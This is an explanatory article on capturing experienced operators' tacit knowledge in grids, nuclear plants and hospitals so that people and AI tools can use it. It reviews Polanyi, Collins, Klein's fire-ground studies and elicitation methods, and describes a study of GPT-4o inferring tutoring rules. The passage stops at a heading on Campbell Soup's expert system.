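# Human-AI teaming for capturing and using expert knowledge in safety-critical operations

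## What experienced operators know and why it gets lost

Human-AI teaming means dividing a job between people and artificial intelligence (AI) systems so that the result depends on both. In power plants, electricity grids, hospitals and aircraft, much of what keeps the work safe exists only as the experience of the people who do it. An AI tool has no access to that experience until somebody draws it out and records it, and many of the people who have it are close to retirement.

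### The unrecorded backfeed path

T&D World, a trade magazine for electric utilities, describes a storm outage at an unnamed electricity cooperative in the American Midwest. Control-room operators received alarms and device signals from several systems but had trouble working out what was happening on one feeder, a line that carries power from a substation towards customers. The cooperative had modified the feeder over the years without fully updating its records. The records omitted a backfeed path, a route by which current could enter the line from another direction, through a normally open tie switch between two circuits. One veteran operator knew about the path, but it was not in the map database, the switching procedures or the control-room display.

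Restoring power took longer and carried more risk. An operator who relies on the map and isolates such a line at the substation end may think it is dead while current can still reach it through the tie. The magazine article gives no figures for the delay and goes on to argue for integrated utility software, so the case helps show how such a gap arises but is weak evidence of how common it is.

Running a grid is a safety-critical operation, meaning work in which a wrong action or a missed sign can kill, injure or cause major damage. An expert in such work can, through long practice, reliably notice or do things that a qualified newcomer cannot yet. The veteran had tacit knowledge, meaning things a person can do or recognise but has not put into words, or cannot. The veteran could have described the backfeed path in a sentence, but the same article also credits veterans with a sense of how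 a grid behaves under stress and of which devices tend to misreport, and it is much less clear that a sentence could convey that. Newer operators lack all of this knowledge and rely on the records. Where the records have gaps, they decide more cautiously and refer more questions to their superiors.

### Polanyi: knowing more than one can tell

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy. Polanyi (1962) wrote in *Tacit Knowing* that "there are things that we know but cannot tell," and his first example was riding a bicycle. A cyclist keeps her balance without being able to explain how, and may ride perfectly well even with a wrong theory of it. A few years later he put the idea in the words people now remember, "we can know more than we can tell". *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, a philosophical critique of later work on the subject,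 starts from that phrase.

Polanyi argued that in any skilled act, a person attends to one thing by relying on many others. A blind man with a stick attends to the kerb at its tip and relies on the jolts against his palm, which he hardly feels as jolts any more. Polanyi called the first kind of awareness focal and the second subsidiary, and he held that a person cannot have both of the same thing at once. A batsman who looks at his bat instead of the ball, for example, misses the stroke. So even an open and articulate expert may be unable to list the signs she works from, because she relies on them while attending to something else.

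He applied the same account to recognition. People recognize a familiar face at a glance, yet almost any description they give of it would fit many other people. The British police of his day had a file of 550 facial features from which a witness could assemble a likeness, but even the finished picture was only one clue among others. Similarly, medical textbooks list the symptoms of each disease, but students still have to learn at the bedside, under a teacher, what those symptoms look like in a patient.

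Polanyi thought that some of this knowledge could be recovered. Motion studies, for example, can identify some of the movements in a skill, and a trainer can use them. But he thought such analysis was always incomplete, because a learner who has mastered the separate movements must still find the knack of combining them. Similarly, instructions work only when the pupil works out, through intelligent effort, what the teacher did not manage to say. A novice may therefore get much less out of a written record of expertise than an experienced colleague would.

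### Collins: three kinds of tacit knowledge

*Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, by the sociologist Harry Collins, separates tacit knowledge into three kinds according to what keeps people from putting it into words. For someone deciding what to record before a colleague retires, this distinction is more useful than knowing only that experts "cannot tell" some of what they know.

Harry Collins's interest in tacit knowledge began in the 1970s, when he visited six of the seven British laboratories that were trying to build a new laser design that American groups already had working. As *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* retells it, no scientist succeeded from published or other written sources alone, and everyone who succeeded had been in personal contact with someone who already knew how. The inductance of a particular lead mattered, and some scientists built short leads that worked because they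 had copied a working machine, without knowing that the length was important. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects that this can hardly be tacit *knowledge*, because nobody knew it. Similarly, a plant can be safe because of an inherited arrangement whose reason nobody on the site remembers, and interviewing the veterans will not recover that reason.

Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could put into words but haven't. Someone may be keeping it secret, but more often the person who knows it does not realise what the other person needs to hear, which Collins calls "mismatched saliences". The backfeed path is an example, since a line on a map or a sentence in a procedure could have recorded it. The article does not explain why nobody wrote it down, but a veteran who had worked around that switch for years may have assumed everyone knew. Collins adds that, until somebody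 says it, relational knowledge seems to the newcomer like any other expertise, because the only way to get it is to spend time with the person who has it. He expects it to come out a bit at a time.

Chicago Reference, summarising Collins's book, describes somatic tacit knowledge as things our bodies can do without our being able to describe how, such as balancing on a bicycle. For example, an operator walking past a compressor may hear that it is beginning to fail. If asked what she heard, she may say that it sounded rough, which helps only people who have heard a rough compressor before. Collins nevertheless thinks people could, in principle, make somatic knowledge explicit. Sound is measurable, so engineers with enough recordings of machines that later failed could reasonably hope to build a detector.

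Polanyi gave such an explanation for balancing a bicycle. To correct a lean of angle α at speed v, the rider must steer into a curve whose radius r is proportional to v²/α, so the curve must be gentler at higher speeds and tighter for bigger leans. No human rides by this formula, but Collins points out that a robot with much quicker reactions might, and he concludes that this part of cycling is less tacit than it seemed.

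*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* disputes that conclusion. A skilled typist knows where the keys are without thinking about them, and the existence of a typing machine does not change how she knows it. On this view, Collins described what machines can do with a task and lost sight of what the person knows. The distinction matters to a plant manager, however philosophers define "tacit". A good detector can give a warning before the compressor fails, but it does not ensure that somebody on shift can still hear the fault when the detector is out of service.

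Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people acquire it by living and working in that community. Collins's example is a master baker. A machine could take over much of the baker's work, but judging how far a loaf may vary depends on what the people who eat the bread accept. A shift supervisor who senses that a crew is losing focus makes a similar judgement. She could name some signs, such as talk dropping off or someone repeating an instruction without seeming to take it in, but none is conclusive, because a quiet crew may be concentrating hard. She judges against how this crew sounds on a good night and what people in the trade consider normal at four in the morning. A checklist can include the hours since the last break or the number of misheard instructions, but on Collins's view nobody can write down the judgement itself, "as far as we can foresee".

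He meant the qualification seriously and says he is not making a prophecy. His book dates from 2010, before large language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text. These systems learn many shared customs from what communities write, so the line he drew now looks less firm for matters that people write about at length. It probably holds up better for the habits of one crew on one night shift, which are rarely written down.

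Collins argues that the three kinds of tacit knowledge usually occur together, as they do in the compressor example. The operator's ability to judge the machine by its sound is somatic. Her knowledge that this particular compressor always sounds bad on a cold start is relational, and she could easily tell someone about it. Knowing how bad it may sound before she wakes a maintenance engineer is partly collective, since it depends on what her workplace counts as a reasonable call. After a single conversation with her, everyone might believe they had captured her expertise when they had recorded only the fact about cold starts.

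### Deciding by recognition

The psychologist Gary Klein and two colleagues studied a related problem, how experienced people make decisions under extreme time pressure, with funding from the US Army. For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) interviewed 26 fire officers about 32 difficult or unusual incidents. The officers had 23 years' experience on average, and none had less than 12. Across the incidents, the interviewers identified 156 decision points, moments at which the officer could have done something else.

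The researchers had expected accounts of hard choices, but officers compared options in only 18 of the 156 cases. In 11 more they had to invent a course of action. In the other 127 they recognised a familiar type of situation and knew from that what to do. About four in five of all the decisions took less than a minute. Eight of the 18 cases in which officers compared options came from one fire at an oil pumping station, which burned for almost a week and was unlike anything the local officers had handled before. People seem to compare options when they lack the experience to recognise a situation.

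Klein and his colleagues called this recognition-primed decision making. *Naturalistic Decision Making and Wildland Firefighting* (Klein, 1995) describes three levels of it. At the simplest, the officer recognizes the type of situation and so knows what to expect, which cues matter, which goals are realistic and what one normally does. When something violates those expectations, the officer looks for another explanation of the situation. When the officer doubts the action itself, they imagine carrying it out, then do it, change it or drop it for the next one. The officer does not compare several options side by side at any level.

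An officer in the 1988 study did all of this in under a minute, while a semi-conscious woman hung from the supports of a road sign above a highway. He thought of the standard rescue harness, pictured fitting it to someone lying face down, and rejected it. He rejected a second kind of strap for the same reason and could find no simple way to adapt it. Then he thought of the belt that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, which buckles from behind. The belt was too big, the woman slipped through it, and a crew on a ladder below caught her. He did not think of tying a rope to her wrists, which would have been simpler.

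This way of deciding makes reasons hard to report, because there was no comparison of options to remember. Many officers told Klein that they had never made a decision and had simply followed procedure. They usually could not point to an earlier fire as their model either, because hundreds of fires had merged into a type. The researchers asked specifically for such precedents and found three. In the best-known of the 1988 cases, a firefighter led a crew into a burning house and sprayed water at what seemed to be the seat of the fire, at the back. The water did not have the effect he expected. He noticed that it was getting very hot and very quiet, did not know why, and ordered everyone out. Within a minute the floor collapsed, because the fire was in the basement. He put his decision down to a "sixth sense". The researchers think he responded to a mismatch he could not name, since heat, noise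 and water did not go together as they normally do in a house fire.

The study also shows how a written rule can leave out the expertise it is meant to capture. "If the roof is about to collapse, get out" is correct but nearly worthless, because the skill lies in knowing that the roof is about to collapse. One officer ordered his crew off a factory roof because it felt spongy underfoot. Every roof can feel spongy to an inexperienced firefighter, and the researchers concluded that firefighters can learn the difference only by walking on both spongy and firm roofs.

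The interviews relied on memory, although most of the incidents were recent and dramatic. When officers could think of no alternative to what they had done, the interviewers sometimes suggested one. The researchers acknowledged that they had largely inferred the decision points, and they did not formally check whether two people would code the same interview alike. Klein and his colleagues also studied how officers decided rather than how well, and they came across some errors of judgement. The study is therefore good evidence that experienced commanders do not feel that they are choosing, but weaker evidence about how they actually think. It provides no evidence that recognition works better than analysis when there is time for both.

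Applying Klein's account of recognition to other settings takes some care. City fire officers see many fires, but a nuclear control-room crew or an airline pilot may go a whole career without a real emergency. These crews and pilots must build their sense of what is typical largely from simulators and routine operation, so recognition may serve them less well when something rare occurs. Klein's review of 25 poor decisions points in that direction, since lack of experience was by far the most common reason for them. In rarer cases, the decision maker had all the information but explained each clue away.

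### Who is leaving, and how fast

If much of this knowledge passes only between people who work side by side, its survival depends on how quickly experienced staff leave and how many newcomers overlap with them. Radiology in the United Kingdom has the most complete staffing count, because every radiology department answers the annual survey. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025* puts the shortage of consultant radiologists at 32%, or 2,313 full-time posts, and forecasts 40% by 2030 on present trends. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) cites older figures, a 30% shortage and a forecast of 40% by 2028, as a reason for bringing AI into mammography. The College has refined its method over the years, so small differences between years' figures mean little.

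Departures matter more to the loss of knowledge than the shortage, which measures doctors against demand. The College expects 21% of consultants to retire within five years and 39% within ten. Among breast radiologists, it expects 22% to retire within five years. Retirement is only part of the loss, as 77% of the consultants who left the National Health Service in 2025 were under 60, and their median age was 50. Had all of them stayed until 65, the service would have had about 9,000 more years of work from them. Four-fifths of the clinical directors who run the departments report that shortages are harming training. With fewer experts in post, those who remain have less time to sit beside a trainee.

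The International Energy Agency counts 1.7 workers approaching retirement for every young worker in nuclear jobs and 1.4 in grid jobs, against 1.2 across the whole economy. Two of every three people the energy sector hires between now and 2035 will replace someone who has retired. According to the agency's news release, *Energy employment has surged, but growing skills shortages threaten future momentum*, the number of newly qualified entrants worldwide would have to rise by 40% to keep the skills gap from widening by 2030. In the United States, the Department of Energy expects "a significant chunk" of the nuclear workforce to retire over the next decade, World Nuclear News reports in *US nuclear workforce continues to grow, report finds*.

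A Government Accountability Office (GAO) audit of the Department of Energy office that cleans up nuclear waste sites shows the effect on safety more directly. *GAO: Staffing problems continue to plague DOE-EM*, an account by the American Nuclear Society, reports that 299 of the office's 856 employees will be eligible to retire by the end of 2030, and that in December 2025 it had 59 vacancies in posts it considers especially important to safety. The auditors had earlier noted that the office's own documents linked staff shortages to missed safety inspections and to accidents, including fires and radiation leaks. These figures, like those above, only count staff, so they can't show whether the people who left took particular knowledge with them, or whether that knowledge would have prevented any of the accidents.

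Knowledge is also lost for reasons other than retirement. *Knowledge Loss Risk Management in Nuclear Organizations*, a 2017 International Atomic Energy Agency report for plant managers, notes that a nuclear plant employs a different workforce in each phase of its life. The designers move on, and the people who run the plant decades later may need knowledge the designers never handed over. Computer systems and storage formats also change over that time, so even careful records need upkeep.

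### What an AI tool can work with

With fewer experts available, organisations turn to AI to help those they have do more. The Royal College of Radiologists reports that three-quarters of UK radiology departments now use AI in some form, but nearly three-quarters of those using it to help interpret images say it has made no difference to their workload. A human-AI team is one or more people and one or more AI systems sharing a task, with rules for who does what and who makes the final decision. Breast screening is a clear example. In the arrangement that Warren and colleagues tested, a human reader and an AI system each examine a woman's mammograms. A pair of human readers makes the final decision if the two disagree or, at one of the two screening centres, if either recommends calling the woman back. Some researchers object to calling software a teammate and prefer "tool", but the choice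 of term doesn't change the description of the work.

The AI in that study reads images, but most tools offered for preserving operators' knowledge are built on large language models. Developers train these models to predict the next piece of a text, adjusting them when they get it wrong. What the models can then write about electrical transformers or pneumonia comes from published material, which won't cover the switches of one rural cooperative.

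The usual remedy is retrieval. When an operator types a question, a search program finds the passages in the utility's own manuals, logs and notes that match it most closely. It gives these to the model with the question, and the model composes an answer from them. Retrieval requires first eliciting experts' knowledge, by questioning them, observing them or analysing past decisions, and then encoding it, which means storing it in a form that people can consult and a machine can use.

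If the Midwestern cooperative had had such a tool on the night of the storm, loaded with its maps and switching procedures, the tool would have drawn its answer from the same outdated records that misled the newer operators. The answer would probably have been clear and confident. One note from the veteran about the tie switch could have corrected it, but someone would first have had to find out that there was something to ask about.

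## Methods for drawing out expert knowledge

Elicitation takes experts' time, which is scarce in an organisation that is losing its experts. Managers need to decide whose knowledge to capture first, and then which method will capture the most in each hour.

### Whom to ask first

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) advises managers of nuclear plants to score each employee from 1 to 5 on two factors and multiply the scores. The attrition factor depends on when the person will probably leave. It is 5 for someone leaving this calendar year or in the next fiscal year, 4 for the third calendar year from now, and 1 for the sixth year or later. The position factor depends on how hard the person would be to replace. A 5 means the person has critical, undocumented knowledge of the site, no replacement is ready, and a successor would need three to five years of training. A 3 means the knowledge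 is documented or colleagues also have it, and a recruit could learn it in one or two years. A 1 means the plant could hire somebody who already has the skills.

In the agency's example, an employee who will leave within a year and has critical, unique knowledge scores 5 × 5 = 25, the maximum. A score of 20 or more calls for immediate action, including a plan with due dates to retain the knowledge, and time for a successor to shadow the departing employee.

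If the same employee planned to leave in the fourth calendar year from now, the attrition factor would be 3 and the total 15. At that level the agency asks managers only to think ahead about how they will fill the post. But a successor may need up to five years of training, so a manager who waits for the score to reach 20 may start too late. An irreplaceable expert who is ten years from leaving scores 1 × 5 = 5, the same as an easily replaced worker leaving this year. The agency partly corrects for this by recommending a retention plan for anyone with a position factor of 5, whenever they plan to leave, because such people also get promoted or move elsewhere.

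Managers tend to give high position factors to people who are simply good at their jobs, so the agency wants the whole management team to review the ratings together. A harder problem is that managers can rate only the knowledge they are aware of. Nobody scoring the staff of the Midwestern electricity cooperative would have given the veteran operator a point for knowing the backfeed path unless someone had already mentioned it. The agency suggests asking colleagues and others who depend on the person's work. It also offers a cheaper questionnaire in which employees list their own tasks, including emergency roles and outage work. But people are unlikely to list what they assume everyone knows, as Collins pointed out.

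### The critical decision method

The agency expects the plan for many of the people at the top of the list to include an interview by someone trained in elicitation. An open question such as "what should your successor know?" is a poor way to start. The fire officers Klein and his colleagues interviewed often said they had just followed procedure, and they gave useful material only when they talked through particular fires. Klein and two colleagues published this way of interviewing in 1989 as the critical decision method.

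The critical decision method has four steps. The interviewer first asks for a real incident that the expert handled and in which experience made a difference. Together they build a timeline of the incident and mark each point where the expert's understanding changed or another action was possible. At each point, the interviewer asks what the expert saw or heard, what it seemed to mean, what the expert expected next and which other actions came to mind. Finally, the interviewer asks "what if" questions that change details of the incident.

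Suppose an interviewer had talked to the veteran at the cooperative a year before the storm. Asked in general about the feeder, the veteran might have mentioned nothing unusual. So the interviewer asks about a night when the feeder puzzled other people in the control room, and hears about a repair during which the veteran told a line crew to stop work. The timeline shows that the substation breaker was already open at that point, so the interviewer asks why the crew had to stop. The veteran answers that the line might still have been live. The interviewer asks how that was possible with the breaker open, and the veteran explains that the tie switch could have been feeding it. Finally, the interviewer asks what would have happened if the veteran had been on holiday, and learns that a newer operator would probably have trusted the map.

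Interviewing like this takes skill. Laura Militello, who joined Klein's research company in 1991 and helped develop the method's successors, describes the difficulties in *The Design, Development, and Application of Cognitive Task Analysis Methods* (Militello, 2026). A session takes up to two hours. New interviewers struggle to find a suitable incident, often ask detailed questions before the order of events is clear, and come away with a jumbled account and many notes.

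The method also depends on memory. Militello cites research in which people told the same story three and five months after the first interview. That consistency is reassuring, but it doesn't show that the story is accurate, since a person can misremember an event the same way every time. Experts also know how the incident ended, which may make the early signs seem clearer than they were.

### What nineteen neonatal nurses noticed

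Necrotizing enterocolitis is a bowel infection, mostly in very small newborns, that kills part of the bowel and often perforates it. In the mid-1990s it killed 20% to 40% of the babies who had it. Catching it early matters a great deal, but its early signs are faint and also appear in babies whose digestion is just immature. *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills* (Militello, 1995) used the critical decision method to find out how nurses recognise it.

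Militello interviewed 19 nurses from the neonatal intensive care units of three hospitals, for one and a half to two hours each. Fourteen had worked in such units for at least five years, and their managers had nominated them as experts in assessing patients. The other five had between one and three years' experience. Each nurse described a case in which they correctly suspected the disease. Militello then asked for a case in which they wrongly suspected it and one in which they missed it. The last two questions are important because an interviewer who hears only success stories can't learn which signs mislead people.

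Militello divided the cases into 117 segments, starting a new one wherever the nurse's view of the baby had changed. Two people independently coded 24 of them. They agreed closely on which signs the nurse had noticed (kappa 0.81, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement) but much less on what the nurse had done (0.50). One person coded the rest, so the findings about signs are firmer than those about actions.

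Nursing textbooks of the time listed the common signs of the disease but often did not separate early signs from late ones. They also focused on the abdomen. The nurses sorted the signs into three groups. Early bowel signs included a swelling abdomen, milk left in the stomach and traces of blood in the stool. Signs of infection included a change in colour or activity, more pauses in breathing and an unstable temperature. Late bowel signs included a hard or discoloured abdomen and the absence of bowel sounds.

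When an experienced nurse saw one or two early bowel signs, she began to suspect the disease and looked for more signs. If she found two or more early bowel signs along with signs of infection, she usually told a doctor or the nurse in charge so that they could consider stopping feeds. If she saw any late sign, she called the doctor at once. Experienced nurses also checked each sign against the particular baby's chart, because most of the signs have a harmless explanation when they appear alone.

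A textbook could have included all of this long before, so much of it is relational knowledge in Collins's sense. One entry in the infection group, "look of the baby", is different. An experienced nurse knows what it refers to, but a new nurse reading it learns only that there is something to look for. The interviews identified a perceptual skill but did not teach it.

Militello was surprised to find few differences between the experts and the newer nurses. She suggested that two years might be enough to learn how to assess this disease. If so, a hospital could get much of the framework from nurses who are easier to spare. But she had only five newer nurses, too few to rule out a real difference. Nurses with ten years' practice may also see the signs sooner, which their accounts of past cases might not show.

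The 1995 study did not test whether nurses who learned the framework caught the disease earlier. A later project came closer to testing this. A children's hospital used critical decision interviews to build training for recognising sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Militello, who helped develop the training, reports that it improved both recognition and patients' outcomes.

### Simulated incidents, thinking aloud, observation and maps

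The US Navy wanted its instructors to be able to do this kind of work without a long apprenticeship, and Militello led a two-and-a-half-year project to simplify it. The result, applied cognitive task analysis, has three parts that an interviewer can use separately. In the task diagram, the expert breaks a job into three to six steps and marks those that need difficult judgement, usually in under 20 minutes. In the knowledge audit, the interviewer uses a list of prompts about aspects of expertise, such as spotting anomalies or making up for unreliable equipment, and asks for a short example of each. In the simulation interview, the expert works through a made-up incident, and the interviewer then asks about each major judgement.

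To test the methods, Militello gave graduate students a six-hour workshop and had 12 of them interview firefighters and 11 interview naval electronic warfare technicians. Subject experts and psychologists rated the training materials the students produced as relevant, accurate and mostly about thinking rather than physical steps. So people can learn to collect usable material in a day, although the raters did not assess whether trainees performed better after using it.

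The simulation interview suits control rooms and cockpits well. The critical decision method needs a real incident, and a nuclear operator may never have had a serious one. Plants and airlines already have simulators, and several experts can face the same simulated failure, which makes their answers easy to compare. But no simulator reproduces everything. An expert who would recognise a failing pump by its vibration can't show that skill if the simulator doesn't reproduce the vibration.

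Think-aloud protocols record what experts say during a task when they are asked to keep voicing whatever comes to mind. Because experts speak as they work, before they know the outcome, this method avoids the problems of memory and hindsight. But talking takes attention away from the work, which can make it unsafe during a real emergency, and experts may never put their quickest judgements into words. Simulators help with the safety problem but not with capturing these unspoken judgements.

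Observers can also watch experts at work. This takes almost none of the experts' time and reveals shortcuts, glances and informal phone calls that experts would not think to mention. But observers do not see why an expert did any of it, and they miss the occasions when an expert noticed something, decided it was harmless and did nothing, which may be most of the skill in a well-run control room. An observer might also have to sit through hundreds of quiet shifts to see one rare event.

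Concept mapping works best for capturing how the parts of a system fit together. The expert and the interviewer draw the parts as boxes and join them with labelled lines. For example, a line labelled "can supply" might run from "tie switch" to "feeder". The expert can see at once what is wrong or missing. A concept map would have suited the backfeed path well, but it would be much less useful for recording how long a crew can safely wait before acting, or what a rough compressor sounds like.

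### How much experts leave out

Writers on elicitation often say that experts leave out about 70% of their decisions when they describe a task. In one study behind the figure, *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), researchers filmed three experts at the University of Southern California teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency cut in the throat to open an airway, and then interviewed them. For comparison, the researchers used interviews with three more surgeons to draw up a full list of 46 steps (14 items of clinical knowledge, 27 actions and 5 decisions).

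While teaching, the experts left out 71% of the knowledge items, 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions. The figure for decisions is the most comparable to the familiar 70%, but it represents only about 11 omissions out of 15 opportunities (three teachers and five decisions). One omission more or fewer would have changed it by almost seven percentage points. The study also covered only one short procedure, so it does not justify applying the number to reactor operators or pilots as if it were a constant. The researchers presented their result as support for earlier work, so the idea did not begin with them.

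The study may also overstate what students missed. The researchers compared transcripts, which leave out anything a surgeon taught silently, such as by showing where to put the scalpel. A step might also be on the list only because the three other surgeons prefer it. However, the experts explained how to perform only 13% of the actions, and beginners need that detail.

The interview results are more useful for planning. On average, the experts described 20 of the 46 steps when speaking freely and 31 when prompted. Prompting therefore recovered 11 of the 26 missing steps, but about a third of all the steps were still missing. The researchers needed several surgeons to build the full list. An organisation should probably interview a second expert rather than hold a second long interview with the first.

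### Inferring the rule from past decisions

All of these methods except observation depend on the expert's ability to explain. An organisation could instead collect the expert's past decisions, with a description of each situation, and ask a large language model to state the rule that seems to connect them. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach in online maths tutoring for children in the first to fifth years of school.

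Cho and colleagues used 700 tutoring conversations that another research group had collected. Each ended with a child's mistake, followed by a novice tutor's actual reply. The earlier group had also asked expert teachers how they would have replied, so every mistake had both a novice and an expert answer. That group had also interviewed four expert tutors and turned the interviews into a three-step framework. The tutor identifies the child's type of error, chooses a strategy from a list, and identifies the intention behind the strategy from another list. Cho and colleagues used this framework to represent what experts can articulate.

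They then gave GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, 320 of the conversations, the most it could take in at once, and told it to extract the expert teachers' thinking. It produced a list of steps. In one variant, the researchers required exactly three steps, to match the experts' framework. In another, they gave the model no conversations, so it could draw only on its training.

For the main experiment, the researchers recruited 100 people without maths tutoring experience for each of five conditions and removed those who ignored the instructions or failed an attention check. Each person studied the guidance for their condition, if there was any, and three worked examples, then wrote replies to five children's mistakes. GPT-4o scored every reply from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring. The researchers subtracted the novice's average score from the expert's on the same mistake, so a positive gap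 means the expert did better.

| Guidance the novices received | Novices | Gap to the expert |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 0.843 |
| Framework from interviews with experts | 87 | 0.429 |
| GPT-4o's steps, without conversations | 85 | 0.482 |
| GPT-4o's steps from 320 conversations, limited to three | 94 | 0.463 |
| GPT-4o's steps from 320 conversations, no limit | 91 | −0.088 |

With the last kind of guidance, the gap between novices and experts was 0.517 points smaller than with the experts' own framework, a difference that chance would rarely produce. Novices who used it scored about as well as the experts, although the margin of error runs from 0.6 points below them to almost 0.8 above. The improvement depended on removing the three-step limit. When the researchers limited the model to the same format as the experts' framework, its guidance worked no better than theirs.

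The improvement was mostly in tone. The model's guidance scored 0.818 points higher than the experts' framework for caring. For usefulness, the difference was about 0.2, judging by the two averages, which was too small to distinguish from chance. The second step in the model's list is to acknowledge the child's effort, and around 60% of the replies in that group opened with something like "Good try". The experts' framework also includes encouragement, but only as one option in a long list. The model's guidance probably did better partly because it gave beginners a definite way to start a reply, and a good human editor could perhaps have done the same with the interview material.

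GPT-4o had both written the guidance and marked the answers, so it may have favoured its own ideas. To check, Cho and colleagues had Grok, a model from another company, xAI, mark the answers again, with similar results. They also asked eight experienced tutors to rate a sample of replies. The tutors' rankings were much like GPT-4o's, but the rank correlation was 0.79 for caring and only 0.54 for usefulness, which matters far more in a control room.

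The attention check is a smaller problem. It asked people which steps their guidance had not included, which probably explains why only one person dropped out of the unguided group, compared with between 6 and 15 in each of the others. The guided groups may therefore have kept more attentive people, which would make them look better than they should in comparison with the unguided group. This hardly affects the comparison with the experts' framework, where the numbers lost were similar.

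Cho and colleagues also had GPT-4o write the replies, using each kind of guidance. With guidance from all 320 conversations, its replies scored 0.246 points higher on average than those it wrote with the experts' framework, and again the gain came mainly from tone. With guidance from only one to three conversations, the results were unstable and no better than with the experts' framework. Generic tutoring tips from two college websites did about as well overall as the guidance from 320 conversations, but replies written with the tips scored 0.4 to 0.6 points lower for usefulness, so the model did extract something specific to teaching maths. Replies based on guidance from a weaker model, Claude 3 Haiku, were worse than those based on the experts' framework. Models have improved a great deal since GPT-4o, so a current one could probably infer a rule from the same material better than this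 experiment suggests.

A better model can't supply information that is missing from the records. Maths tutoring by text is an unusually favourable case for learning from records, because the tutor works from the same words that the model later reads. A switching log shows that an operator opened a breaker at 02:14, but not the flicker on a display that prompted it or the three actions the operator rejected. A hospital record of a baby's temperature and feeds would leave out how the baby looked. A rule that matches past decisions also may not be the rule the expert used. If an operator always reduced load on hot afternoons because a certain transformer was faulty, a model could conclude that heat was the reason and keep advising unnecessary reductions after someone replaced the transformer.

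Mistakes in safety-critical work can also do more harm than a poor reply to a child, which wastes a little time. The experiment measured only replies written minutes after reading the guidance. For now, the result is a good reason to try the method on frequent, well-recorded decisions in safety-critical work and to have experts examine the resulting rules, but it does not justify letting novices act on those rules unsupervised.

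### Language models as interviewers

Companies could also have a language model interview the expert. A model can be available at the end of every shift, doesn't get impatient, and can interview hundreds of people at little cost. Cho and colleagues mention two papers from 2025, one by Zuin and colleagues and one by Kuks and colleagues, on using language models to collect knowledge from employees across an organisation. But in their view, earlier work had left open whether knowledge drawn out by a language model helps anyone make better decisions. Their own experiment addressed this question for rules inferred from behaviour, not for interviews.

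*Expert Mind* (Cervera, 2026) proposes a more cautious division of work for the energy industry. Experts give recorded interviews of 60 to 90 minutes and think aloud while they solve real or simulated problems. Software transcribes the recordings, and a language model sorts the content into facts, decision criteria, signs of anomalies and good practices. The expert approves each item before the system stores it. Cervera has not yet tested the system, but aims for more than 85% of its answers to be accurate.

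Expert approval is a sensible check for a model's misquotes and inventions, but a weak one for omissions. A surgeon who forgot to mention a decision while teaching may well overlook it again when approving the list. An independent expert, or a beginner who tries to follow the list, is more likely to notice that it is missing.

Any interviewer also has to judge what is worth asking about, and that depends on who will need the answers. In *Interview with a project manager for the dismantling of core systems*, a German interview from 2024, a nuclear engineer explains how the knowledge staff need changes over a plant's life. While the plant is running, they need to know why a component has a particular design, so they can explain to an inspector why it is still safe. During dismantling, they need to know what it weighs, what metal it contains and how to take it apart. The engineer describes a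 feedwater tank 50 metres long, into which clean water flowed at some points and contaminated water at others. A crew that takes one sample from the clean side may conclude that the whole tank is clean. Staff knew where each flow entered, but the engineer thinks nobody at the time cared about the differences in contamination, so an interviewer in those years, human or AI, would have had little reason to ask about them.

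The same engineer distinguishes an impression, such as the feeling that something is shaking, from a fact, such as a sensor reading of 5.7 g where 1 g is normal. The interviewer and the engineer both prefer to work with the reading, and for engineering purposes they are right. But someone eliciting knowledge should also record the impression, and label it as one, because the person who felt the shaking may have noticed it before anyone thought of fitting a sensor.

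### Comparing the methods

Expert time is the easiest requirement to measure. The nurse study took a total of 28 to 38 hours of nurses' time for one disease, not counting transcription and coding. Inference from past decisions can also require expert time, although it appears to need almost none. The tutoring experiment relied on expert teachers who had written a new reply to every mistake in the collection, and an organisation with only raw logs might have to ask its experts for the same kind of work.

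| Method | Expert's time | What it tends to miss | How to check the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical decision interview | Up to two hours a session | Routine skill, and signs the expert never consciously noticed | Have two people code the transcript; ask other experts about the same signs |
| Simulation interview | The scenario plus questions | Anything the simulator leaves out | Put several experts through the same scenario |
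| Think-aloud | The length of the task | Judgements too quick for words | Compare the talk with a recording of the actions |
| Observation | Almost none, but many hours for the observer | Reasons, and decisions to do nothing | Ask the expert about specific actions afterwards |
| Concept mapping | One or more working sessions | Timing and perception | Have a second expert correct the map |
| Inference from past decisions | Little if good records exist, otherwise a lot | Whatever the records omit | Test the rule on decisions the model has not seen |

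Testing against unseen decisions is the strictest of these checks, but it is easy only with inference. An interviewer can still use it by setting aside a few incidents and asking a newer operator to handle them with the rules collected so far. If the operator makes a mistake, the interviewer knows what to ask the expert next.

Organisations can also combine methods to make up for what each one misses. *Using the Delphi Technique and Critical Decisions Method* (2026) describes how researchers used critical decision interviews to write realistic sepsis scenarios for nursing students. They separately asked a panel of sepsis leaders to agree on what the course should contain and how to teach it. The interviews supplied details of particular cases, and the panel made the course less likely to depend on one nurse's habits.

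By the same logic, a plant could use a map or a questionnaire for facts about equipment, and critical decision interviews with several people for judgements they have had to make. Simulated incidents would cover emergencies nobody on site has experienced, and inference would be worth trying if the plant has hundreds of well-described decisions. None of these methods would teach a newcomer to hear a failing compressor. To teach that, the expert would probably do best to spend their remaining hours walking round the plant with the newcomer.

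## Recording expert knowledge so that AI tools can use it

Elicitation leaves an organisation with transcripts, notes and maps. The form in which it stores them affects how easily people can trace an AI tool's answer to its source and correct it. Companies first had to choose such a form on a large scale in the 1980s, when they built expert systems, which apply recorded rules to solve problems in one narrow field.

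### Campbell Soup's 151 rules

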